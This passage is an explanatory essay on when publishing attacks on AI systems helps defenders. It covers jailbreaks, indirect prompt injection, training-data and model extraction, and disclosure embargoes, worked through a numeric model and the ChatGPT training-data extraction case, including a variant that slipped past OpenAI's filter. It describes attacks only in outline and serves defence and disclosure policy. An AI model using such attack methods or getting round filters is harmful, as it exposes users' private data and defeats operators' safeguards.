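# Who has to act: how the number and reach of defenders change the value of publishing AI attacks

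## What publishing an attack does and who has to respond

In computer security, disclosure means telling other people about a weakness in a system. Weaknesses in artificial intelligence (AI) often come to light as attacks, which are methods that make an AI system do what its developer tried to prevent, or that use AI to harm a third party. Researchers publish these methods in papers, blog posts and code so that others can check them and build defences, but people who would misuse the methods can read them too.

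An attacker can try a published method the same day, but a defender, meaning any party whose action can reduce the harm, gains nothing until someone puts a fix in place. The fix may be a software patch, a new filter, a retrained model or a changed procedure in an office that has no AI of its own. The value of publishing depends a good deal on whether one company can make the fix for every user at once or thousands of organisations must each act for themselves.

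### Kinds of attack

The best-known attack on chatbots is the jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help that its developer used training or filters to block. For example, a chatbot might refuse to draft a scam email, then draft it for a user who finds the right input. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests.

Prompt injection targets AI applications. In the indirect form, the attacker hides instructions in content that the application reads, such as a web page or an incoming email, and the application follows them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) use the term "indirect" in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, to distinguish this from text that the user types in. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, gives the example of a company's support bot that starts recommending a competitor. The bot breaks the application's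 rules but none of the underlying model's safety rules, so the first fix has to come from the firm that built it. The model's developer can also help. As Vassilev and colleagues explain, a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, and a model that separated them more reliably would make every application built on it safer.

Other attackers want information. Training data extraction gets a model to repeat material it was trained on, such as a private person's address. Model extraction uses a model's answers to reconstruct the model, as when a rival firm imitates a paid service. Vassilev and colleagues report that this method cannot produce an exact copy but can produce a different model with similar performance. Attackers could also steal the model's weights directly, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review that governments commissioned,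 found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

In the last kind of attack, the AI system works as designed, but the attacker uses it against someone else. In a case reported in 2019, criminals used speech-generating software to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. The victim was the company that took the call, and it could have been targeted even if it used no AI.

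### Full and coordinated disclosure

A person who finds an attack chooses whom to tell. Under full disclosure, the finder makes everything public, typically with a working demonstration and sometimes without warning the vendor. The reasoning, according to *Disclosure Choices* by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), is that customers learn how serious the problem is, can press the vendor and can protect themselves, while other researchers can reproduce the result. CERT/CC has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. A finder may instead publish a limited version, which tells users enough to act but leaves out details that would speed up an attacker. Under private disclosure, a vendor tells only its own customers about a flaw. CERT/CC considers this often impractical for widely deployed or open source software.

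Coordinated disclosure is the usual compromise. The finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, then publishes after a fix or an agreed date. The period of secrecy in between is called an embargo. Software security has used the practice for about thirty years, and *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes extending it to flaws in machine-learning models. The practice assumes that somebody can fix the flaw and that the fix will reach the people who depend on the system. CERT/CC's manual, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), warns that knowledge of a flaw "can increase adversarial advantage if deployers are left without recourse".

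### What attackers and defenders gain

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it during the debate that followed OpenAI's staged release of its GPT-2 language model. They noticed that much of the debate borrowed its concepts from software security, where openness often favours defenders. They focus on the security value of disclosure, which is the harm that publication prevents minus the harm it enables. This measure leaves out the other benefits of open research, such as scientific progress, so a paper with a negative security value may still be worth publishing.

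How much an attacker gains from publication depends first on counterfactual possession, meaning whether they would have discovered the knowledge anyway or heard it from other attackers. Researchers often add that some other group would soon publish the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe would rule out that excuse and have researchers ask what the whole field should decide. The gain also depends on the attacker's capacity to absorb and apply the work. Some attackers do not read research, cannot follow it, or lack the necessary equipment, and a ready-made tool helps them far more than a theoretical result does. Publication therefore helps people most when they are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", with enough skill to use a method but too little to discover it.

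AI may be changing the first of these factors. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) argues, using game theory, that as searching for flaws with AI comes to take almost no effort, an adversary will find the flaw whether or not it is disclosed. The defender's only head start is then access to a newer model than the adversary has. If that is right, secrecy delays attackers less than it used to and publication helps them less. But the paper models an idealised adversary, and Shevlane and Dafoe had earlier warned against considering only the most capable attackers.

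The benefit to defenders also depends on whether they already have the knowledge and whether they can use it. A warning is redundant when the one way to misuse a technology is obvious to everybody, but very valuable when it reveals one of a system's many hidden weaknesses. Publication also has to attract people to look for a solution, which the framework lists as resources for solution-finding, and a solution has to be available. Some weaknesses can be fixed with a superficial change, others lie in the basic design, and an attack may be strong enough to overwhelm any defence.

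Evidence from software suggests that this route works. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a system for reporting AI flaws, cites studies in which disclosure by third parties improved security and led companies to release patches much faster. Those companies could fix the flaws with patches, so the finding applies to AI only to the extent that attacks on AI can be fixed in a similar way.

The framework's last factor is the difficulty and cost of getting a solution to the places that need it, which Shevlane and Dafoe divide into centralisation and solution adoption. Centralisation is about how many parties must act. A solution may be "imposed centrally, such as a change to the code of a website", or it may require "action from a large population of individuals". Solution adoption is about how readily each party will act. Updating a program takes a user little effort, while replacing hardware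 can be expensive and changing a social habit can be hard.

The number of systems that need a fix doesn't determine how burdensome the fix is. A popular phone app may have millions of copies to update, yet each update takes almost no effort. A single company with complete control of its system may still hesitate to add a filter that would also block many of its customers' legitimate questions.

### A website and a lock

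Shevlane and Dafoe compare software with mechanical locks to show how much fields differ. When somebody reports a flaw in a website, the owner changes the code and the fix takes effect at once for every visitor. Programmers can often write such a patch within weeks, and it removes the flaw entirely. Attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, since there are always people attacking software. These conditions favour publication, at least after the vendor has had time to prepare.

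In 2003 a computer scientist published a weakness in master-key systems, in which one key opens every door of a hotel or office building. He showed that a person with an ordinary key could work out the master key. He wrote that there was no simple and completely effective countermeasure short of giving up the master-keyed system. No one could fix all the locks centrally, so each building's owner would have had to pay for new ones and lose the convenience of a master key.

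In *Keep it secret, stupid!*, Blaze (2003), who had published the attack, described receiving many angry letters from locksmiths, most of whom claimed both that everyone already knew the trick and that it was too dangerous to publish. He had heard that the trade had known of it for over half a century without warning customers. Students and burglars had long been able to get master keys. Locks that resist the attack existed, but customers who didn't know of the risk had no reason to ask for them. On this account, publishing the attack gave attackers little new information and gave buyers a choice. However, it helped people buying new locks far more than people with old ones, and Blaze, who had his own conduct to defend, relied on hearsay for what the trade knew.

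### Why AI may resemble the lock

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that the security value of publication will be negative in a significant fraction of AI cases, more so than in computer security. Their main reason is that AI can stand in for a person, so its misuse often exploits ordinary social life. The telephone fraud worked because people take a familiar voice as strong evidence of who is speaking, a useful habit that no company can patch.

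Shevlane and Dafoe give two reasons to doubt the common reply that defenders can detect AI-made content, perhaps with the same model that produced it. First, attackers can train against a detector. The University of Washington team behind Grover, a model that generates fake news articles, found that articles that slipped past its detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector got many of the new examples to train on. Second, detectors can be hard to deploy. A detector for cloned voices might require surveillance of calls and a lot of computation, and would sometimes flag innocent conversations.

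The conclusion rests on comparisons between cases, not measurements, and the two authors call their analysis preliminary. It also dates from 2020, and its examples are mostly new capabilities such as text generators. A jailbreak of a chatbot on one company's servers is different. It resembles the website in that one party controls the system, but it looks harder to fix, since a new filter or retraining may leave part of the weakness in place. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers who try to bypass safeguards still succeed at a high rate. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) applied the same framework to the release of whole models and also reached only a tentative conclusion, because so many factors influence the balance. "AI" is probably too broad a category for a single answer, and it is better to start with who controls the system.

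### Who can change the system

A deployment mode is the way a model reaches its users. The simplest mode for defenders is the hosted model, which runs on its operator's servers. People use it through a website or an app, and other software uses it through an application programming interface (API). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the powers of the operator, usually the developer, which include monitoring use, limiting the rate of requests, revoking access, updating safeguards and discontinuing the model. Users don't have to do anything for these changes to take effect, and may not notice them. For instance, OpenAI's *Changelog* for 24 November 2026 describes a model name, "chat-latest", that stays the same while the company regularly updates the model behind it.

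Some users reach a model through a downstream deployer, an organisation that builds a product on somebody else's model. In that case, both the operator and the deployer may have to act. The operator can still change the model, but only the deployer can change the application's instructions, the data it reads and the actions it may take. Many deployers choose a pinned version, a fixed release that their application keeps using after newer ones appear, so that its behaviour stays the same. The operator can put a filter in front of a pinned version, but a retrained model reaches the application only when the deployer switches. The operator can force deployers to switch by retiring old releases. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company told developers on 2 June 2026 that it would remove several older image models on 1 December and named the replacement, but developers still had to switch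 their applications over. People who use these products need do nothing unless the product is a program they must update.

A model may also run on the user's own phone or computer. If the maker of the device or program supplies the model, the maker prepares an update and each device has to install it. Much software updates itself over the internet, so the owner often only has to leave automatic updates on and the device connected. Owners who have turned updates off, or whose devices no longer receive them, keep the old model and its weaknesses.

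Developers have the least control over open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. A developer has none of an operator's powers over a downloaded copy. Model hubs, the sites where people share and download weights, can remove files. *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier to casual misuse, though it does not stop a motivated person who finds another copy. The developer can release a corrected version but cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the main remaining means of control therefore lie with distribution platforms and downstream deployers. Some copies run at inference providers, companies that run models on their own servers for paying users. These providers can protect their own customers much as the operator of a hosted model can.

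The effect of a fix then depends largely on whether the person holding a copy of the model wants it. A hospital that runs an open-weight model behind its own assistant has every reason to install a defence against prompt injection. Someone who downloaded the model to get forbidden help has no reason to install a fix for a jailbreak, and can trivially disable external safeguards such as content filters, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out. Fixing a jailbreak may thus depend on the attacker's cooperation, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats the risk of disclosure as especially significant for open-weight models that "cannot be centrally patched". However, a skilled attacker with the weights can remove the safeguards anyway and gains little from a published jailbreak. Publication mainly helps less skilled attackers and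 anyone who can use the same method against a similar hosted model.

When criminals use AI against a third party, changing the model may help, but the criminals can switch to another model. The bank, school or company they target has to protect itself, usually by changing how its staff decide what to believe. The table compares this case with the deployment modes.

| Deployment mode | Who must act | What a fix consists of |
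|---|---|---|
| Hosted by its developer | The developer, as operator; users do nothing | A new filter, a retrained model, or the removal of an abusive user's access |
| Built into another firm's application | The operator for the model, the downstream deployer for the application | For the operator, the same changes as above; for the deployer, a move off a pinned version, new instructions, or tighter limits on what the application can read and do |
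| Run on a device | The maker, and the owner where updates are not automatic | A software update that contains a new model or filter |
| Downloaded as weights | Every holder of a copy, including inference providers and downstream deployers | Corrected weights or an added filter, which each holder must install; a model hub can also remove files |
| Any mode, when attackers use the model against a third party | The institution that they target | A changed procedure, such as confirming a payment request through a second channel |

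## How the number and speed of defenders change the value of publishing

The small model below illustrates how much depends on which defender has to act. It does not come from a published source, and its numbers are round guesses.

Suppose a researcher finds an attack that some attackers already use. Let u be the misuse per day if the researcher says nothing, and v the extra misuse per day that publication causes. Misuse against each defender stops when a fix takes effect, after TN days without publication or TP days with it. TN and TP are exposure times, meaning the time between attackers learning of an attack and a given user having protection. Let w be the share of all misuse that falls on a given defender.

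Without publication, the total misuse through a defender is u × TN. With publication there is more misuse each day but usually for fewer days, which comes to (u + v) × TP. The value of publishing is the difference, weighted by each defender's share and added up over all defenders:

Net value = sum of w × [u × TN − (u + v) × TP]

Publishing helps through a particular defender only if TN/TP exceeds 1 + v/u, meaning that publication shortens the exposure by a larger factor than it raises daily misuse. If daily misuse becomes five times as high, the fix must arrive in less than a fifth of the time. The size of the system doesn't change this condition. Shevlane and Dafoe compare a flaw in Facebook with one in a much smaller website and say that greater potential harm amplifies the effect of disclosure, whether that effect is good or bad.

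The ratio v/u expresses counterfactual possession as a number. When most attackers already know a method, as Blaze believed of the master-key trick, v is small and even a modest speed-up justifies publishing. When no attacker would have found it, u is close to zero and no fix comes fast enough. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a related result with a game between software vendors, their users and a hacker. The vendors release updates, which protect users but also reveal the flaw, and each user decides whether installing them is worth the effort. Disclosure can be the best policy in this game only when the hacker could have searched for an unknown flaw with little effort. If AI makes such searches almost effortless, as *The Oracle's Gambit* predicts, that condition will hold more often.

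### Worked numbers for three defenders

Let u be 1 and v be 4, so publication makes the attack five times as common. A value of +100 then means publishing prevents as much harm as 100 days of misuse would cause without publication. The operator of a hosted model might take 200 days to notice the attack unaided, but 5 days to block it after reading about it. Deployers on pinned versions have to test a new version before they switch, so they might take 300 days without publication and 180 with it. For open weights, the figure is 365 days in both cases, which represents a year in which nobody installs a fix.

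| Defender | TN | TP | TN/TP | Value of publishing at once | Value with 30 days' private notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of a hosted model | 200 | 5 | 40 | +175 | +195 |
| Deployers on pinned versions | 300 | 180 | 1.7 | −600 | −480 |
| Holders of open weights | 365 | 365 | 1 | −1,460 | −1,340 |

Only the hosted model passes the test, which requires a ratio above 5. Publication leads deployers on pinned versions to act 120 days sooner, but their users face five times the misuse for the remaining 180 days.

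The overall result depends on how misuse divides among the three systems. If 90% falls on the hosted model, 7% on pinned versions and 3% on open weights, publishing at once is worth about +72. With shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, it is worth about −66, even though the defenders behave the same way and most of the misuse still goes through the hosted model, which is fixed fastest. A small shift toward the slower defenders turns the gain into a loss because a year of exposure does much more harm than a quick fix prevents. If the hosted model and the open weights were the only two systems, publishing would do net harm once open weights accounted for more than about 11% of the misuse.

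These are shares of misuse, which may differ a lot from shares of users. A model that few people use for ordinary work could still attract many of the people who want forbidden help.

The results are also sensitive to v. If publication raised misuse by only half (v = 0.5), the threshold would fall from 5 to 1.5. The pinned versions would then have a small gain of +30, and the mix of 80%, 10% and 10% would have a gain of about +139. The value of publishing a particular attack therefore depends partly on how many attackers already have it, which outsiders can rarely observe.

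### What private notice adds

The last column of the table assumes each defender gets 30 days of private notice before publication. Defenders start work on the fix when they receive the notice. Misuse continues at the ordinary rate u until the fix takes effect, and the extra misuse v applies only to the days between publication and the fix.

The operator of the hosted model finishes on day 5 and never faces the extra misuse, so the value rises from +175 to +195. The deployers on pinned versions still need another 150 days when the attack becomes public. They suffer 180 days of ordinary misuse and 150 days of extra misuse, a total of 780, compared with 300 if nobody had published. Their value improves from −600 to −480, and the value for open weights improves from −1,460 to −1,340. The overall value is now about +102 for the first mix of shares and about −26 for the second.

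Advance notice saves v for each day of the embargo on which the defender would otherwise have been exposed. A defender who finishes before the embargo ends avoids all of the extra misuse, while one who needs longer avoids only the first 30 days of it. Those 30 days are a sixth of the extra misuse for pinned versions and about a twelfth for open weights. The embargo would have to last 150 days for publishing to break even for the pinned versions alone, and about 63 days for the second mix.

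The calculation also assumes that the notice reaches everyone, which is often impractical for widely deployed software. If the researcher tells only the operator, the deployers start their 180 days when the attack becomes public, and their value falls to −630. The two mixes then come to about +91 and −41. The operator's head start is still useful, but it doesn't help deployers who must make their own change.

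A more basic problem with the figure of +195 is that it compares notice followed by publication with complete silence, when a researcher could also report the attack to the operator and never publish it. If the operator would fix it in 5 days without publication, the private report produces the whole gain for the hosted model. Publication adds nothing to that gain but still harms the slower defenders. Compared with a private report alone, publishing after 30 days is worth about −74 in the first mix and −182 in the second.

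Publication can still be worthwhile if the prospect of it makes the operator act. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this effect with a social planner, such as a public body like CERT/CC, who sets a protected period before disclosure, and a vendor who decides when to release a patch. Since the vendor bears only part of its customers' losses, it typically releases the patch later than would be best for society. The planner's best response is to shorten the protected period so that the vendor hurries, and sometimes the patch then comes out on the day of disclosure. The model also weakens the usual argument for giving vendors more time, since a longer period does not always produce a better patch.

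Suppose the operator in the illustration could block the attack in 5 days but takes as long as the deadline allows. A 30-day embargo then gives 30 days of ordinary misuse and a value of +170, slightly worse than publishing at once. A 7-day embargo gives +193. Without any deadline, the operator might take months. In the first mix, the benefit of threatening to publish after 30 days outweighs the harm to slower defenders if the operator would otherwise have taken more than about 112 days to block the attack. In the second mix, the threshold is about 258 days.

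Vendors may also have their own reasons for delay. Peter Swire's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* separates the security motive for secrecy from the competitive one. A company may keep a flaw secret to avoid losing customers, even when disclosure would make those customers safer. *FLARE-AI* cites studies in which companies patched faster after third parties disclosed flaws, which is consistent with vendors needing outside pressure.

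Still, the theory applies to defenders who respond to pressure. Arora and his co-authors describe a vendor with customers and a reputation to protect. A disclosure deadline puts no pressure on someone who downloaded a model to misuse it, and probably little on a small firm that has forgotten which version of the model its product uses.

### Waiting for the last defender

The formula adds up each defender's exposure, so the number of defenders has no effect by itself. Fifty defenders who each carry 2% of the misuse and take 20 days on average have the same total exposure as one defender who carries all of it and takes 20 days. The number matters when the outcome depends on the last defender to act, as it does when an embargo is meant to protect everybody.

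Suppose that n defenders start their fixes at the same time, and that their fix times are independent and exponential with an average of m days. "Exponential" means that a defender who has not yet finished is as likely to finish today as on any earlier day. The first defender finishes after m/n days on average. The rest are then in the same position as at the start, so the next one takes another m/(n − 1) days on average, and so on until the last, who takes another m days. The expected wait for all of them to finish is m × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n), which is 2.28 times m for 5 defenders and 4.50 times m for 50.

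If each defender takes 20 days on average, the last of 5 finishes after about 46 days and the last of 50 after about 90. Ten times as many defenders only doubles the wait, but it makes a fixed embargo far less likely to be long enough. The chance that a single defender finishes within 30 days is 78%. The chance that all 5 do is 28%, and for all 50 it is about one in 300,000. An embargo for many defenders either runs much longer than most of them need or ends with some of them exposed.

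The exponential assumption is convenient but probably too optimistic, because it implies that every defender eventually finishes. The independence assumption may be too pessimistic, because firms waiting for the same supplier's patch tend to finish close together, which shortens the gap between the average finishing time and the last.

Notifying more parties harms secrecy more directly. If each party has a 2% chance of leaking during the embargo, and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak among n parties is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or 10% for 5 parties and 64% for 50. In the second mix, 30 days' notice improved the result by 40, from −66 to −26. On the pessimistic assumption that any leak happens on the first day and reaches every attacker, a leak would erase that improvement, so the average improvement would be about 36 with 5 parties and 15 with 50. A longer embargo would protect more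 of the slow defenders, but it would also give each party more time to leak. For defenders outside the embargo, a leak is worse than publication, because attackers learn the method and those defenders do not.

In *Efficiency of Vulnerability Disclosure Mechanisms to Disseminate Vulnerability Knowledge* (2007), Hasan Cavusoglu, Huseyin Cavusoglu and Srinivasan Raghunathan analyse a coordinator who sets a single grace period for several vendors with the same flaw. Each vendor weighs the cost of a patch against its own losses. The coordinator's best policy always leads to a patch when there is only one vendor, but it cannot guarantee that every vendor will release one when there are several. If they all do, the common grace period falls between the periods the coordinator would have set for each vendor alone.

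This last finding differs from the arithmetic above, where more defenders need a longer embargo, because the vendors in the 2007 model respond to the deadline while the exponential defenders work at a fixed pace. The coordinator can therefore hurry slow vendors instead of waiting for them. AI providers with staff and paying customers are probably closer to the vendors, and downstream deployers with no security team are probably closer to the exponential defenders. Cavusoglu and his co-authors also found that warning selected users before a patch exists does not necessarily make society better off.

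### When attackers can choose the slowest provider

The discussion so far assumes that each attacker stays with one system. Suppose instead that attackers can move freely among similar hosted models from four companies. The same attack works on all four models, and the companies fix it after 3, 5, 7 and 90 days. The average is about 26 days, but the attack remains usable for 90, and the three quick fixes only redirect the misuse to the fourth company.

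When u is 1, v is 4, and all four companies would need 200 days if nobody published, publishing reduces harm if attackers stay where they are and increases it if they switch. If they stay, average harm is about 131 after publication, compared with 200 without it, so publishing is worth about +69. If they switch, average harm is 450 and publishing is worth −250. Cutting the fastest company's time from 3 days to 1 would protect no outside victims, but the slowest company could save 83 days of exposure by matching the company that took 7.

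Economists call this a weakest-link problem. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) compares systems whose reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts (total effort), on the lowest effort (weakest link) or on the highest (best shot). Varian assumes that each participant chooses how much effort to make by weighing its own benefits and costs, and that nobody can keep the benefits of reliability to themselves. Participants are therefore tempted to rely on the efforts of others, which is called free riding.

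In the weakest-link case, effort above the lowest level is wasted, so the participant with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for all. Varian finds that adding participants makes a total-effort system more reliable but a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody with little reason to try.

Publishing an attack may involve all three cases at different stages. The search for weaknesses looks like total effort, since every additional tester may find something. Inventing a fix looks more like best shot, since one good filter design can serve everyone who learns of it. Protection against attackers who switch providers depends on the weakest link. So having many companies could help to discover a defence but make it less likely to cover every route.

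The comparison holds only partly, because an AI company keeps some of the benefit of a fix. Its users are safer from prompt injection whatever its rivals do, and its reputation suffers less if criminals go elsewhere. The weakest-link result applies mainly to jailbreaks that help someone harm a third party. In those cases, a company that is slow to fix the attack may bear little of the harm its delay allows.

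### When many defenders are a reason to publish

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, gives reasons to think that having many defenders favors disclosure, whereas the calculations above suggest that it favors secrecy. He begins with two rival slogans, "there is no security through obscurity" from computer security experts and "loose lips sink ships" from soldiers. He assumes that disclosure has two separate effects, helping attackers and helping defenders, and that each may be large or small.

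This produces four situations, which he calls paradigms. Open source software is the typical case in which disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little. Military secrets are the reverse. If disclosure helps both sides a lot, the question is whom to trust with the information, as when a government shares intelligence with local police. If it helps both sides little, the information is already effectively public. Shevlane and Dafoe illustrate the military case with land mines, whose positions an army has no reason to publish because it would learn little from outsiders.

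On the attackers' side, Swire's central variables are the number of attacks, how much attackers learn from each one, and how freely they talk to one another. His earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), already distinguished first-time attacks from repeated ones. A hidden trap may surprise the first intruder, but a program attacked thousands of times a day soon loses any secret its defence relies on. Chatbots seem close to the second case, since users can easily try new wordings and share the ones that work. In the illustration, such learning raises u over time and so lowers v/u.

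The learning variable is hard to measure. In Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), security writer Adam Shostack called the article's model "semi-mathematical" because it ranks factors as high or low without attaching numbers. Swire agreed in his reply that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn. He also took up the suggestion that a hacker needs only adequate information and can work out the rest by trying. To the extent that this is true, he wrote, attackers as a group are closer to knowing everything already, and there is less reason to keep flaws secret.

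Swire expects disclosure to help more when defenders are numerous and scattered, cannot be told privately, and have no chain of command that can order them to act. An army can instruct every unit without informing the enemy, but publication may be the only way to reach the users of a free program, who have no commander.

So the large number of defenders that lengthens TP in the illustration is also a reason for TN to be long. When there are many defenders, they are slow to act after publication, but without it they may never hear of the problem. The table's figure of 300 days without publication for deployers on pinned versions assumes that somebody would eventually have reached them. With TP at 180 days, publishing would help in their case if they would otherwise have stayed exposed for more than 900 days.

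With open weights, the value of publishing depends on who holds the copy. Suppose a hospital would install a defence against prompt injection 30 days after reading about the attack, but would otherwise hear nothing for a year. For that hospital, publishing is worth 365 − 5 × 30 = +215, which is higher than the value for the hosted model. The value of −1,460 applies to holders who never install a fix. Scattered defenders strengthen the case for publishing when they want the fix and have no other source of news, and weaken it when they are indifferent or when the person holding the model is the attacker.

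Shevlane and Dafoe summarise a 2010 study in which Shapiro and Siegel asked when a government should publish information that terrorists could use, such as weaknesses in nuclear power plants. The answer depends on how likely the terrorists are to have the knowledge already, which corresponds to v/u, and on whether the government can use openness to find and repair weaknesses, which corresponds to TN/TP. This agreement suggests that the two ratios are the right things to ask about, but it doesn't show how large they are for AI.

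### What the model leaves out

The model treats the rate of extra misuse as constant from publication until the fix. Evidence from software suggests that the rate falls over time. Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites work by Browne and colleagues, who found that the total number of exploits grows roughly as the square root of the time since disclosure. On that pattern, exploits are most frequent in the first days, and the total after 180 days is 6 times the total after 5 days, compared with 36 times at a constant rate.

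The direction of the error depends on the period that the guess of 4 per day describes. If it describes the first 5 days, the model's estimate of the harm to slow defenders is too high. The value for pinned versions rises from −600 to 0, the value for open weights rises to about −171, and the second mix changes from −66 to about +123. If it describes the average over a whole year, the model's estimate of the early rush is too low. Even the operator who needs 5 days then gains only about 24, and the second mix falls to about −217. An early rush also makes short embargoes more valuable for fast operators, who can finish before it begins. Browne and colleagues studied software flaws, and misuse of a jailbreak may follow a different curve.

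Partial fixes matter more for hosted models, where the illustration makes publishing look most favourable. The illustration assumes that a fix ends the misuse, which a filter or retraining may not achieve. If every fix blocks only 70% of attempts, then over one year the operator's users face 5 days of misuse at 5 per day and 360 days at 1.5 after publication. Without publication they face 200 days at 1 and 165 days at 0.3. The value of publishing falls from +175 to roughly −315. To break even, the fix would have to block about 89% of attempts.

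This omission generally counts against publishing. The example probably overstates the loss because it assumes attackers keep trying a method that mostly fails. Some would give up and others would look for a variant that works, so the true effect depends on how determined they are.

The model also considers only one attack, but publishing it may help protect models that don't exist yet. Developers can use a published attack to train and test the next generation, and other researchers can look for the cause that several attacks share. Leaving out these benefits makes publishing look worse than it is. In the second mix, the harm and benefit of publishing at once would balance if its lessons later prevented as much misuse as occurs in 66 days at the ordinary rate. That seems plausible for an attack that reveals a weakness in how most developers train their models, and much less so for a variation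 on a familiar trick. But attackers learn from papers too. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that knowledge can transfer in both directions, as when the design of a detector helps somebody evade it.

Finally, the calculation treats every misuse as equally harmful and assumes that publication increases misuse by the same amount everywhere. If each misuse through a pinned version or open weights did twice the damage of one through the hosted model, the first mix would change from +72 to about −14. Slow defenders might well face the worse harms, for example where a hospital or a bank relies on an old version. If the hosted model is much more capable than the others, the fastest defender may instead face the most serious misuse, in which case the calculation undervalues publishing.

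Assuming a uniform v is the weaker of the two assumptions, since skilled people who have open weights gain little from a published jailbreak. If v were 0.5 for open weights and stayed at 4 elsewhere, the result for the second mix would change from −66 to about +62.

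## How the operator of a hosted model fixes a published attack

In the worked example above, the operator of a hosted model takes 5 days to block an attack after reading about it. OpenAI has done this at least once, blocking a variant of a known attack 5 days after receiving a report. In two other cases with known dates, the change came about three months after researchers notified the operator. The delay depends on the kind of change and on the operator's willingness to make it.

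### From notice to protection

An operator first has to learn of the attack, from a private report, a publication or its own records. The records help even when nothing stopped the attack at the time. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, assume that an operator can recognise a harmful answer afterwards but not while the model is writing it, because users see the text as it is written and a thorough check is slow or expensive.

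The operator then tries to reproduce the attack. A model can respond differently to the same input, so one failed attempt doesn't disprove a report. A working example from the person who found the attack saves time.

The operator then judges the attack's severity, which depends on how much it unlocks. A jailbreak that produces one rude answer is a nuisance, while a universal jailbreak can let someone use the model's help throughout a long and harmful project. Peng and colleagues add that an operator has time to react when causing harm takes many exchanges, but may have none when a single answer is enough. Developers grade reports themselves, often by criteria they keep private. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, say that a finding in one developer's top class might barely interest another. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager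 at MATS, a research training programme, and Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers.

The quickest change is usually a filter. An input filter checks a request before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the answer. Because a filter sits outside the model, it protects every user at once, including those on pinned versions. Withdrawing or restricting an API feature also takes effect for everyone, including customers who used it honestly.

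Suspending an account works immediately but stops only that user, who may open another. A broader approach is to limit sensitive capabilities to approved users. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the document on testing and safeguards that accompanies the model, describes a programme that reserves the most sensitive cybersecurity and biological capabilities for "trusted defenders".

Retraining the model takes longer, since the operator has to prepare examples, train the model and check that it hasn't lost other abilities. Customers who have pinned an older version also don't get the new model automatically. The operator can instead retrain the filter, which takes less compute because the filter can be a much smaller model than the one it protects. The operator has to test any change on ordinary requests first, because a mistake reaches everyone at once.

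### Training data from ChatGPT

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to make ChatGPT reproduce text it had memorised during training. The researchers recovered more than ten thousand passages for about $200, and they estimated that spending more would yield over ten times as many. Some of the output contained real email addresses and phone numbers.

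According to the team's blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, one member noticed the model behaving oddly on 11 July 2023 while working on something else. On 31 July the team matched the output to a public dataset and realised it was training data. They sent OpenAI a draft of the paper on 30 August and published on 28 November, after a standard 90-day period.

Nasr and colleagues mention that several independent researchers came across the same odd behaviour soon after they did, in early August, without realising that the text was training data. So by November the trick was partly public, and the paper added the reason an attacker would care about it.

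The date of OpenAI's response is unclear. Breitenbach and Wood (2024), in *Bye Bye Bye*, say in one place that OpenAI was filtering the attack by the time the paper came out and in another that it started afterwards. A filter was in place by 6 December, 98 days after the first notice, when Chakravarti (2023), in *ChatGPT will take serious offense if you ask it to repeat*, reported that a harmless request resembling the attack had produced an error message. The filter was therefore also blocking people who were not seeking private data.

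Breitenbach and Wood worked on security at Dropbox, which used OpenAI's models in its products. In January 2024 they found that the filter stopped the form of the attack that the paper had emphasised but missed a close variant. The variant extracted training data from GPT-3.5, the model that Nasr and colleagues had attacked, and from the more capable GPT-4, which they had not tested. Dropbox reported this on 24 January, and OpenAI asked for 90 days. Five days later, on 29 January, Dropbox saw that OpenAI had extended the filter to cover the variant. Dropbox published its account on 19 March, with OpenAI's permission, before the 90 days were up.

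The quick response is encouraging, but OpenAI was extending an existing filter. In the two months between the paper and the extension, anyone who read the paper and experimented a little could have found what Dropbox found.

Nasr and his co-authors had predicted this sort of gap. Their blog post distinguishes an exploit, a particular way of attacking a system, from the vulnerability that makes it possible. Here the exploit was a type of prompt, and the vulnerability was that the model had memorised a good deal of its training data and could stop behaving as its developer had trained it to. A filter for the prompt leaves both weaknesses in place, and they expected these to be much harder to understand and patch. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the research, describes two attacks that undo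 this trained behaviour and recover thousands of training examples.

### Part of a model's weights

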